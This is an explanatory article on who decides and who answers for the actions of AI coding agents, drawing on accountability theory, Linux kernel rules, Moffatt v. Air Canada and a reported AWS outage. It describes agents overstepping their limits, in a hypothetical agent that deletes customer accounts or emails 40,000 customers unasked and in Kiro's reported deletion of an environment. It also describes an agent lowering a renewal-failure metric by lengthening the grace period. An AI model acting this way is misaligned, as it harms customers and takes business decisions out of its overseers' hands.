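# Who decides what an AI coding agent does, and how to tell whether its action was right for the business

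## How an AI coding agent comes to take an action

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out software tasks in several steps, including running commands. A language model alone only produces text, so someone who asks a chatbot to fix a program must paste in the code it returns, run it and see whether it works. A coding agent searches the files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again itself. It can work on a customer database or a payment service in the same way if somebody has given it access. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the agent Claude Code, makes the same distinction in its documentation between assistants that reply with text for the user to apply and a system that makes the changes itself.

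Most professional programmers now work with AI coding agents, though surveys disagree about how large the majority is. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), based on more than 15,000 responses between May and July 2026, 90% of professional developers reported using agents at work at least weekly, and 68% daily. JetBrains sells programming tools, and it reweighted the answers by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with its own products. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that 59% of 1,100 respondents used agents at work in late April, and 37% of all respondents used them daily. Students and executives also answered that survey, but their inclusion does not explain the gap, because the figure for full-stack developers was also 59%. Stack Overflow's figure for 2025 was 31%, but it came from the company's annual survey. According to Our World in Data's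 *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), respondents to the annual survey chose to take part and are not a random sample, so the apparent doubling compares two different groups.

AI coding agents make changes to companies' businesses that no employee individually chose. People disagree about who decides on these changes, who should answer for them, and how to tell whether they were right for the business. Much of the disagreement depends on how an agent comes to take an action.

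### The task: "reduce failed renewals"

Suppose a company sells subscriptions and charges its customers' cards every month. Some charges fail because the card has expired or the account is short of money. The company retries the card on a fixed schedule, and the customer keeps access for a grace period. If no retry succeeds by the end of that period, the subscription lapses. An employee on the billing team types "reduce failed renewals" into a coding agent. The employee, acting for the company, is the delegator, which means the person or firm that gives the agent its task and permissions.

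The agent could do this in at least four ways: change the schedule for retrying cards, lengthen the grace period, email customers, or delete duplicate accounts. Deleting duplicates could help because a customer who signed up twice may have an abandoned account whose old card fails every month.

### One turn of the loop

The harness is the ordinary software between the model and the company's systems. It passes information to the model, checks permissions and carries out the actions the model proposes. In Anthropic's product, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness.

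The harness first assembles the text that the model will work from. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how Codex, the company's coding agent, adds the user's input to a larger set of written instructions for the model. Besides the employee's three words, these can include standing instructions from the vendor (a company that makes the model, the agent tool or the platform the agent acts on), notes that the employee's company keeps for its agents, a list of available tools, and the results of earlier steps. A model can handle only so much text, so the harness also has to manage what goes in, as InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) explains. If the company's refund policy isn't in that text, the model has to proceed without it.

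The model then produces either an answer for the user or a request to use a tool. The first request here would probably be harmless, such as a database query that counts last month's failures by the reason the bank gave. The request is only text, and nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool. According to *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of UT Austin course slides, people commonly misunderstand this and think the model runs the tool itself.

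Before running anything, the harness checks the request against its permission rules. In Claude Code, according to *Module 1*, an independent training page, this check has three possible results. "Allow" runs the tool at once. "Ask" prompts the user to approve or reject the action. "Deny" blocks the tool and returns an error to the model, which can then try something else. Action approval means permitting a particular action before the agent takes it. In the typical case described in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), the agent stops midway through a task to ask permission to run a command, and the developer says yes or no, often without looking closely.

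A program can also decide in the person's place. With an "allow" rule, somebody decides once for all later cases, and some products go further. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) studied the documentation of four coding agents. One vendor, Cursor, describes a product that itself approves proposed code changes when their risk falls below a threshold that a person set once.

If the request passes, the harness hands it to the operating system or to an outside service, which carries it out. The harness then adds the output, as text, to the model's context, and the loop starts again. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools and replies to the user. In one of UT Austin's examples, a user asks in two short sentences for a fix to the handling of empty searches and for the relevant checks, and the agent runs six commands, including a code search and two rounds of tests.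 Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* sorts such steps into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, so the agent is normally the first to check its own work.

An agent usually submits its code changes as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone reviews before it joins the main code. This code review gives a person another chance to check what the agent has written. But an action here means any step with an effect outside the model, such as editing a file, running a command or calling a web service, and many such steps leave nothing to review. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without any trace in the resulting code. An email to customers leaves no trace there either.

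### Who has shaped the action by then

The vendor's influence comes first, because training gives the model its habits. UT Austin teaches that training on human ratings favours confident, take-charge answers over hedged ones, and that agents therefore tend to call existing code a mess and rewrite more of it than anyone requested. This is a lecturer's explanation, and the slides include no measurement to support it. The evidence about the harness is firmer. The same slides report a test in which LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, kept the model fixed and changed only the harness. The score on 89 tasks rose from 52.8 to 66.5 out of 100. The largest single gain came from requiring the agent to run a check on its work. Without that rule, the agent would reread its own code, find it fine and stop. Whether an agent tests a change before it finishes can therefore depend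 on an instruction that the billing employee has never seen.

Vendors also set the defaults. Farrag and Saber examined fifteen mechanisms that force a check at some point between the task and the software's release. Vendors state the default setting for six of them. The researchers had to infer it for the other nine, so a company that has kept the default settings may not know which checks are switched on.

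The organisation decides which accounts the agent can access, can confine it to certain files, programs and network addresses, and sets the merge rules, such as requiring a person to approve every pull request. In the Stack Overflow survey, 60% of respondents said they block agents from making unapproved changes to systems. Teams also write down their commands, conventions and safety rules for agents, often in a file called AGENTS.md. An obsolete note there misleads every future session, as UT Austin warns its students, so a line that an engineer wrote last year and forgot can still affect renewals today.

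The user sets the task and gives any approvals along the way. UT Austin's example of a good request states what the user should observe when the work is done, which behaviour must stay as it is, and which change the agent must ask about first. A request like "Reduce failed renewals" states none of these. When Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, the autonomy they gave their agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. The sample was not representative, but if the pattern holds, the latitude an agent gets on a billing job depends more on who the user is than on the kind of work.

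The model decides whatever these people have left open, unless it stops to ask. "The agent decided" is then true in the sense that no person made the choice, although several could have. People still influenced the choice through training, which shaped the tendencies behind it, but nobody at the vendor had this company's customers in mind.

### Three kinds of decision

Some of the model's technical choices, such as which function to edit or how to phrase a database query, hardly matter to anyone outside the engineering team. If the result works and other engineers can maintain it, the business has no stake in which option the agent chose.

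Other choices are about operations on production, the live system and data that customers depend on. Examples include whether to run a change at noon or at night and whether to take a backup first. A mistake here can interrupt the service or destroy records, even when everyone agrees on the purpose of the change.

A management decision is a choice that commits an organisation's money, customers, data or priorities. How long to let people use the service without paying is a management decision whoever makes it, even if it is set as a number in a settings file. The three kinds of decision are hard to separate in a coding agent's work because a single change can involve all of them. Changing that number from 7 days to 21 is a trivial edit, and putting it live is a routine operation, but the change also gives every customer whose card has failed two more weeks of credit.

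### Who decided what about the renewals

Suppose the agent changes the retry schedule. The schedule is a short list of days in the code, so the change goes through a pull request, and the company's merge rule requires a second engineer to review it. The user decided that failures should fall, and the organisation decided that somebody must look at the code. The model chose this remedy over the other three, along with the days and the number of attempts. Choosing those numbers involves judging how hard to press people who may have no money in the account, and how many failed charges the company is willing to put through. The reviewing engineer can see the numbers and could object to them, though the review may focus on whether the code runs.

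A change that lengthens the grace period goes through the same review, but it can lower the reported number of failed renewals without any customer paying. This happens if the company's reports count a renewal as failed only after the grace period ends, because the number then drops as soon as the change goes live. The analyst who chose that way of counting probably had good reasons and did not anticipate that an agent would work to reduce the count. The employee who typed the task may not know how the reports count failed renewals.

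Emailing customers doesn't change the code. The agent calls an email service without opening a pull request, so merge rules don't apply. Whether anyone sees the message before it is sent depends on the permission rule for the email tool. If an administrator once set that rule to "allow" so that the agent could send test messages, the organisation has decided that the agent may send email, but the model's output determines who receives each message, what it says and when it is sent. The agent could email 40,000 customers this morning to say their payment failed, and even offer them a discount, without anyone in the organisation having decided that it should.

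Deleting duplicate accounts is the riskiest of the four, since without a backup the company may never get the records back. The harness might well be set to "ask" before running such a command, in which case the employee sees a line of database code and approves it. That line contains a definition of "duplicate", perhaps two accounts with the same surname and postal address, which would also cover a married couple who each pay for a subscription. The model wrote that definition, and people disagree about whether the employee decided on it by approving the command.

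No person compared the four remedies in any of these cases. Whether a person checks an action also depends mostly on its technical form and little on how much it matters to the business. Under the rules imagined here, a second engineer reviews a one-line edit to the retry schedule, but nobody reads a message to all customers before it goes out.

### Accountability, authority, cause and liability

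Suppose the deletion goes ahead and several hundred paying customers lose their accounts. "Who is responsible?" can then mean at least four things, and each may have a different answer.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens on the European Union, gives the standard definition of accountability in the study of government. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever is entitled to demand the account. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the subscription company, the actor might be the head of billing and the forum the chief executive, who asks why an agent could delete accounts at all, decides whether the explanation is adequate, and can dismiss the head of billing if it is not. The actor can also be a whole organisation,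 and the forum can be a court or an auditor with no managerial authority over the actor.

Consequences range from fines to public embarrassment, and someone other than the forum may impose them. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, even if none follow in the particular case, because without it the actor is merely supplying information. He acknowledges that other scholars require only reporting, justification and debate. This disagreement matters a good deal when the actor is software, which can produce an explanation on request but has no job to lose. Bovens also separates accountability from transparency, which need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. By that standard, a complete log of the agent's commands is useful evidence for an inquiry, but it is not accountability if nobody is responsible for holding one.

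Authority is permission to act, which the employee had through the access the company granted. Causal responsibility belongs to whatever helped cause the loss, which here means the model's definition of a duplicate, the employee's click, the administrator's access rule and, further back, the vendor's training. Liability is a legal duty to bear or repair a loss, and it may fall on the company, which has taken money for subscriptions that its customers can no longer use. A person or company can have one of these without the others. The head of billing may have to account for a deletion that she neither caused nor knew about, and the company may owe refunds even if every employee acted sensibly.

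Farrag and Saber make a similar separation for each event in a software project, recording who may act, who did act, who must check, who bears the consequences under the vendor's terms, and what record survives. They took Bovens's definition as background, but their scheme covers only the actor's half. The forum, which asks the questions, does not appear in the documents they collected, so each company must decide who will fill that role.

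## The view that a person must decide, because a computer cannot be held accountable

Bovens's definition of accountability requires an actor who may face consequences, and a coding agent has no job to lose. Some people conclude that a person must make the decision, because nobody can hold a computer to account for it. They often quote a photographed page, supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course: "A computer can never be held accountable" and "Therefore a computer must never make a management decision".

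### Where the sentence comes from

A Twitter user called @bumblebike posted the photograph in February 2017, on the 17th according to the blog post *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* (2023). Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about programming with AI, collected what people know about the page in *A computer can never be held accountable* (2025). He believes nobody had shared it online before @bumblebike did. @bumblebike said that the page came from internal training in 1979 and, in December 2021, that a flood in 2019 had destroyed the original along with most of their belongings. @bumblebike had also asked about it at an online meeting of a retirees' club, but almost nobody of the right age was left.

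Willison had asked for help finding the page's source in June 2024. Jonty Wareing replied that somebody had found the page while going through their father's work documents, and that he had written to IBM about it. An IBM archivist told Wareing that he had searched the collection several times without finding the presentation. The failed search is only weak evidence against the page's authenticity, because IBM's branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived.

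A photograph of the page has been online since 2017, but the year 1979 and the connection with IBM rest on one Twitter user's word. Nobody has shown who wrote the page, how many employees saw it, or whether IBM ever treated it as a rule. Later attributions don't strengthen the case. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, presents the page as a slide from an IBM presentation and cites a tweet as its source. Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, on IBM's own website, credits the sentence to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" without saying where to find the manual. The article recommends keeping people involved, but concludes that there is no hard-and-fast line between decisions for AI and decisions for people.

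The argument may still be a good one, whoever wrote it.

### The missing premise

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Nobody can ever hold a computer accountable.
2. Whoever makes a management decision must be the one who answers for it.
3. Therefore, a computer must never make a management decision.

This argument assumes, without saying so, that the one who decides must also be the one who answers for the decision. The conclusion doesn't follow without that assumption. Suppose the subscription company announces that its head of billing will answer for every change the agent makes to the grace period, and the agent then raises the period from 7 days to 21. Nobody can hold the agent accountable, but the chief executive can ask the head of billing why customers now get two more weeks of credit, and can dismiss her if her answer is poor. She is accountable for the decision even though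 she didn't make it.

The principle that somebody must answer for every management decision is easier to accept, but it would allow the arrangement with the head of billing. Anyone who wants the full ban therefore has to explain why the person who answers for a decision must also be the one who makes it. One possible reason is that people choose more carefully when they expect to face the consequences. Another is that the person who made a choice can best explain it. It may also be unfair to blame someone for a choice they didn't make.

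The ban also covers only management decisions, so somebody has to notice which of an agent's edits contain one.

### Three meanings of "held accountable"

If holding someone accountable means being able to punish them, the claim about computers is close to true today. A company can withdraw an agent, but there is no good evidence that the agent would have chosen differently to avoid being withdrawn. The claim that a computer can never be held accountable is stronger. Johnson, a philosopher who works on the ethics of computing, reviews two proposals that would make it false in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014). Hellström (2013) suggested that robots could respond to praise and blame, much as a system trained by reinforcement learning responds to rewards. Asaro (2012) compared robots with corporations, which can bear responsibility although they are not human. Johnson replies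 that Hellström has shown only that people will be inclined to treat robots as responsible, not that they should. In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable than it is to hold humans accountable*, Masley questions the focus on punishment, arguing that social punishment is only a means to a goal.

Deterrence also only partly supports the idea that whoever decides must be the one held accountable. The prospect of being fired can make the head of billing careful about which powers she gives the agent and which checks she requires, but not about a choice she never sees.

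The claim that a computer cannot be held accountable is weakest if accountability means being able to explain and justify a decision. An agent will readily give reasons for choosing 21 days, but they may not describe what produced the number, because the model generates them afterwards as new text. Matthias points out in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a neural network contains no readable list of what it has learned, so people can only infer this from its behaviour. But he observes in a footnote that people cannot look into one another's heads either, which is why there are examinations and psychological tests.

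A person may also be unable to explain a decision fully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes American judges who relied on software that scored how likely defendants were to offend again. The method was proprietary and the judges did not fully understand it, so they could give only an incomplete account of their decisions. Even a computer that explained its decisions well would not be accountable under Bovens's definition, because it faces no consequences.

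Accountability can also mean having a reputation to lose, as it does in Willison's *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026). When Willison managed engineers at larger organisations, his team used other teams' software without reading the code. He could trust those teams because bad work would have damaged their professional reputations. He writes that Claude Code has no such reputation, though it has been "proving itself anyway".

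People can learn about someone's past work from their reputation, which also gives that person something to protect. A coding agent can have a record of past work, but it has nothing of its own to protect. Its vendor has a reputation to protect, though one customer's botched renewals would probably do little damage to a large vendor's. The agent's record is also a less reliable guide to future work than a colleague's, because the vendor can replace the model, and a new model may behave differently on the same task.

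### Weizenbaum, Nissenbaum and Matthias

Older works on computing make a stronger case for a ban than the page attributed to IBM does. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers ought not to do some tasks, even if they can. He reasoned that nobody knew how to make a computer wise, so nobody should give a computer a task that demands wisdom. This argument doesn't depend on accountability, because a computer might still lack wisdom even if it could pay fines and explain itself perfectly, or if a manager agreed to answer for its choices.

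It is hard to say which business decisions demand wisdom. Deciding how long to give credit to people who have run out of money may, while choosing between Tuesday and Thursday for a retry probably doesn't. The worry about giving up judgement is also an old one, and it isn't confined to machines. *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment*, a 1977 technical report by Mowshowitz, described how elected officials had followed entrepreneurs in delegating authority to professional managers. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the question of whether turning decisions over to computers makes people less able to understand and fulfil their own responsibilities. A billing team that never sets a grace period may eventually be unable to tell whether the agent has set a sensible one.

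The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum was more concerned with how computers help people avoid being held accountable. Her *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) identified four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits them. The first is "many hands", meaning that so many people contribute to a system that no one of them is clearly to blame. The second is that people excuse "bugs" as a natural hazard of software. The third is that people use the computer as a scapegoat, because once they have one explanation for a harm they tend to underestimate the part that people played. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which helps cause the death but has no intentions. The fourth is that software companies own their products but disclaim responsibility for them in their terms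 of service.

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, is a standard example of the problem of many hands. Over two years in the 1980s, it gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface and poor investigation of accident reports. One operator had become so used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, that she or he did not notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame a single person, even though many of those involved could have acted differently.

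Matthias went further and argued that sometimes no person deserves the blame. He starts from the idea that people ordinarily hold someone responsible for an action only if that person knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine has an operating manual that describes what it will do. The operator is responsible for the results while the machine works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

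When a machine learns while it works, it can be hard to hold a person responsible for what it does. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, and the delay causes considerable financial loss. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, because no person meets the usual conditions for being responsible for the harm, and the machine can't be responsible either. Nearly two decades later, he told The Irish Times (2023) that there was still no accepted solution.

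Matthias's responsibility gap fits coding agents only in part. The model inside a coding agent doesn't normally retrain itself on the job, as the lift in his example does. Still, nobody can tell by inspecting the model what it will do when asked to "reduce failed renewals", and it may work too fast for anyone to follow. But the company controls what the agent can access, and can foresee that an agent with permission to delete accounts may delete the wrong ones. Matthias grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, even if it isn't responsible for what one lift did on one day. Similarly, the head of billing might be to blame for letting the agent delete accounts, though not for the model's definition of a duplicate.

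Nissenbaum and Matthias together suggest a practical reason for making the person who decides also answer for the result. After the agent has deleted the records of several hundred paying customers, everyone involved can offer a true excuse. The employee did not write the definition of a duplicate, the administrator did not choose the command, and the vendor had never seen the customer records. A named employee who had to choose the definition would have no such excuse.

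Neither Cooper and colleagues nor Matthias goes as far as a ban, however. Cooper and colleagues attribute the four barriers to how organisations produce and use software rather than to anything essential to software itself, which suggests that a company could lower the barriers without taking decisions away from the agent. Matthias thinks that doing without learning machines is unrealistic. He considers a system that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. Requiring an expert to verify each diagnosis would defeat the system's purpose, since nobody would need the machines if there were enough experts to check them all. A company that uses agents to save its engineers' time faces a milder version of the same problem.

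The philosopher Robert Sparrow did use the gap to argue for a prohibition. According to Johnson, he argued in 2007 that using autonomous weapons is unethical because no human can be responsible for what they do. The argument on the IBM page is similar, but it requires only that the machine can't be held accountable, while Sparrow's requires that nobody can be held accountable for what the machine does.

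### Willison stops reading every line

Willison has applied the sentence to coding agents. He tells programmers that because the computer can't be accountable, accountability is "your job as the human in the loop", meaning the person who stays involved in an automated process. His version drops the ban, so the agent may choose how to write the code, provided that the programmer answers for it.

By May 2026 Willison was finding that role uncomfortable. He had earlier drawn a firm line between "vibe coding", in which someone accepts code without looking at it, and professional work, in which someone uses agents with full care. He now admitted that he no longer reviewed every line his agents wrote, even for production. He was confident, for example, that Claude Code would correctly write a routine component that runs a database query and returns the results. He felt guilty and wondered whether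 it was responsible to use code he hadn't reviewed. He also noted that software development had been organised around people writing a few hundred lines a day, and that a programmer with agents might produce 2,000.

He compared his new habit to how he had once used other teams' software, reading the code only when something went wrong. But he also saw in it the "normalisation of deviance", in which people get used to departing from a safe practice because nothing bad has happened yet. Each time the model writes correct code without close supervision, he becomes more likely to trust it at the wrong moment. His account of his own work shows how a programmer with 25 years' experience who takes accountability seriously can end up answering for code he has not read, though one person's account cannot show how common the habit is.

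Strictly speaking, Willison's example doesn't break the rule on the IBM page, because a component that returns query results involves only technical choices. But a programmer who doesn't read the code can't be sure that all its choices are technical. Willison's confidence that the agent writes sound code wouldn't lead him to check whether the company can afford a longer grace period.

### Managers already answer for choices they did not make

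Critics of the ban point out that managers ordinarily answer for other people's choices. A head of billing answers for the analyst who sets the retry schedule, and for payroll software that nobody in her department wrote. Johnson argues more generally that people can decide to use a machine nobody fully understands and still insist that a human answer for it.

In other areas, the law already makes a party pay for harm even if it was not at fault (strict liability), and can hold an employer liable for what an employee does (vicarious liability). Johnson cites Santoro and colleagues (2008), who use such practices to reject the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. She also cites Nagenborg and colleagues (2008), who argue that engineers have a professional responsibility for the machines they build, whether or not they can control them. She concludes that if a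 responsibility gap appears, it will be because people chose to allow it, not because the technology's complexity forced them to. She sees good reason not to allow one, because human responsibility keeps pressure on developers to make their products safe.

Defenders of the ban can reply that the analyst is accountable too. When a retry schedule goes wrong, the head of billing can ask the analyst what he knew, compare his answer with what colleagues remember, and warn or dismiss him. He knows this when he chooses the schedule. She can answer to the chief executive partly because the analyst answers to her. Payroll software can't be questioned, but it follows written rules, so she can know in advance what it will do. She has less of both protections with a coding agent, because it is less predictable than payroll software and the threat of dismissal does not deter it.

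The reply shows that answering for an agent is harder than answering for an analyst, but not that it is impossible. The head of billing can still explain why she gave the agent access to the grace period, what limits she set and how she checked the results. She can't justify the choice of 21 days unless she examines it and finds her own reasons for it. The legal examples don't remove this difficulty, because a company can be liable for a loss even if nobody has to explain it.

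Naming the accountable person in advance also matters. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, warns that when a whole organisation shares accountability, often no one is accountable. The rival view, that an agent may decide if whoever delegated the task answers for it, therefore depends on a named person or firm.

### What follows without the missing premise

If one party can make a decision and another can answer for it, the argument doesn't prove that a computer must never make a management decision. But since somebody must answer for a management decision and a computer can't, the argument can still support a narrower rule that an agent should make one only where a person or organisation is already in a position to answer for it.

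That narrower rule would still have stopped the subscription company's agent from emailing 40,000 customers, because nobody had agreed to answer for a mass mailing or considered whether the agent should be able to send one. The rule would allow the longer grace period if the head of billing had accepted responsibility for it, knew that the agent could change it, and could reverse the change. Making her responsible only after customers complained would not be enough, because she would be explaining a decision she had no chance to prevent.

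The rule doesn't require a person to choose the number of days or to approve each action. It also doesn't address Weizenbaum's argument. If deciding how hard to press customers who can't pay takes wisdom that a computer lacks, it would be wrong to leave that decision to an agent, even if a manager were willing to be held accountable for it.

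## The view that an agent may decide if whoever delegated answers for it

On this view, a company may let a coding agent make a decision, even a management decision, as long as the person or firm that delegated the task answers for the result. The delegator can't pass that responsibility to the agent, so the head of billing can't excuse a longer grace period by saying that the agent chose it.

This delegation principle removes an excuse but doesn't limit what an agent may decide. A company could accept it and still let the agent set prices.

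### How firms answer for employees and tools

Companies already separate doing the work from answering for it. Many plan projects with a RACI matrix, a chart that lists who is responsible for each task (does the work), who is accountable (answers for the result), and whom to consult or inform. Under the delegation principle, an agent can replace the analyst responsible for the retry schedule, but not the head of billing, who is accountable for it.

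The delegation principle doesn't settle how much care is enough when a firm uses a coding agent. Firms answer for employees and for tools on different grounds, and an agent resembles both. An employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake even if it chose and supervised them carefully. When a tool causes harm, a court more often asks whether the user was careless. Suppose the subscription company's agent deletes the accounts of several hundred paying customers. If the law treated the agent like an employee, the company would have to pay however careful it had been. If the law treated the agent like a tool, keeping backups and testing the command on a copy of the data might give the company a defence, although it would still owe customers the service they had paid for.

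The case for holding a company responsible for its agent's decisions rests partly on incentives. The company chose to use the agent, set its limits and gains from its speed. If it could avoid responsibility by blaming the agent, it would have a reason to give the agent the decisions most likely to cause trouble.

### Programmers who answer for their agents' code

Some well-known programmers who adopted coding agents early apply the principle to their own work. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, studied what four of them published in 2025: Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger, Mitchell Hashimoto and Simon Willison. The researchers went through blog posts and a recorded coding session paragraph by paragraph, noting what the person and the agent each did. All four regarded responsibility for the outcome as a professional obligation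 that they couldn't pass to the agent, even when the agent had written the code.

They had different ideas of how to meet that obligation. Willison took it to mean delivering code he had proven to work, and Hashimoto took it to mean making the final judgement before release. Ronacher held that ownership stays with the person however much of the code the AI wrote. Steinberger looked after the overall design and checked the code selectively, so he answered for some code he hadn't verified himself.

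The four programmers are weak evidence for the delegation principle, because they also made most decisions themselves. Their agents could draft specifications and suggest alternatives, but had no authority over the architecture or the choice of technology. The researchers also picked people with established reputations, who may feel more strongly about owning their work than the average employee.

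A survey that the same researchers ran in August and September 2026 is more informative, because agents were by then making more of the decisions. The researchers used answers from 242 people and classed 171 of them as users of coding agents, meaning that they used AI tools for software development, worked with agents at least monthly and named at least one agent tool they used. Among these users, two tasks that the four programmers had kept for themselves in 2025 had become joint work. The researchers attribute one change to agents' better handling of context and the other to better planning. But users and non-users still agreed overwhelmingly that developers must be held accountable for an agent's mistakes.

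Ververs and colleagues recruited respondents through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany. The survey therefore doesn't represent programmers in general. It also asked about developers' accountability, and a programmer can agree that developers should answer for their agents' mistakes while still thinking that a manager who ordered them to use the agent should answer too.

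### The Linux kernel's rules

Anyone who submits AI-generated code to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, must take full responsibility for it. Submitters add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to each patch (a proposed change) to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to contribute the code under the project's licence. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, forbids AI agents from adding this line because only humans can legally certify the statement. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, make sure that it complies with the licence and sign it. If an assistant finds and fixes a bug, it must leave the report for a person to review and "must never send anything itself".

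The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also requires contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. If they can't, the maintainers, who decide which patches to accept, may reject the work without reviewing it in detail. This comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense, because the maintainer can question the submitter, who has to justify the patch and may see it rejected.

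The kernel's rules are stricter than the delegation principle. An agent may choose how to write the code, but one person decides whether to submit it and another decides whether to accept it. If the subscription company had a similar rule for email, its agent could draft a message to 40,000 customers but not send it.

Kernel developers found it harder to agree on how to mark AI help. At a 2025 summit they agreed that human accountability for patches was non-negotiable and that contributors should disclose their tools, as It's FOSS reported in *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The Linux 7.0 rules therefore told contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the agent and model version. In July 2026 Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, proposed shortening the tag to "LLM", for large language model, because the product names gave software companies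 free advertising. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, passed on the proposal in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (2026) and noted that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches.

The shorter tag lasted only a few months. On 8 October about 30 kernel developers met in Prague and agreed to drop it, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use* (2026). Only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes counted during the development of Linux 7.3 carried the tag, while one maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used language models. The published rules on AI assistants no longer mention the tag. Linuxiac explained in *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* that the proposal to remove the tag left the guidelines on generated content unchanged, so contributors should still describe their tools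 in the notes that accompany a patch.

Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, objected that a disclosure policy makes the project's expectations clear, even if some people ignore it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that the project wouldn't forbid tools for particular jobs: "I expect people to understand what they are doing." His position fits the delegation principle, since the submitter answers for a patch whichever tool produced it. But without a reliable label, maintainers can't easily find out whether AI-assisted patches fail more often, which would help them decide how much review such patches need. The old tag couldn't have provided this information either, because too few contributors used it.

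Torvalds's own work that month shows how hard his standard can be to apply. According to Linux Stans, he received a report of a bug in code too obscure for him to follow, and used language-model tools to understand it. A test program then confirmed the bug and exposed three more, all dating from 2013. The test gave him evidence that didn't depend on the model's explanation. Without such a test, a submitter who relied on an agent to explain the code could repeat the agent's mistake to the maintainer in good faith.

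### *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and California's AB 316

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer for incorrect information from the chatbot on its website. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but didn't get the reduced fare.

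Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who heard the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". He ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

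The result fits the delegation principle, but Rivers based it on his finding that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, not on a rule that a company is liable for everything its software outputs. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore have had a defence. Barry Sookman's *moffatt v air canada a misrepresentation by an ai chatbot* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may itself have been such a tool. The tribunal's decisions don't bind the courts.

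The chatbot in effect changed Air Canada's refund policy for one customer. Nobody at the airline had decided to offer refunds after travel, but it had to pay Moffatt roughly what he would have received under such a policy. The subscription company could face a similar claim if its coding agent emailed customers a discount that nobody had approved.

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The person suing still has to prove the case, and the defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or argue that someone else was at fault. Because the law applies to both developers and users, it doesn't settle how a vendor and its customer should divide a loss, which also depends on their contract and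 on product liability law.

### The AWS outage of December 2025

Courts can treat a company as a single party that must pay, but the company still has to work out which of its people should be held responsible. An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, shows how difficult that can be.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on the outage, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, they described a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system in mid-December. They said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

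Amazon published a rebuttal describing a "brief" interruption, in one of its 39 geographic regions, to Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their cloud spending. It said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program can use. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

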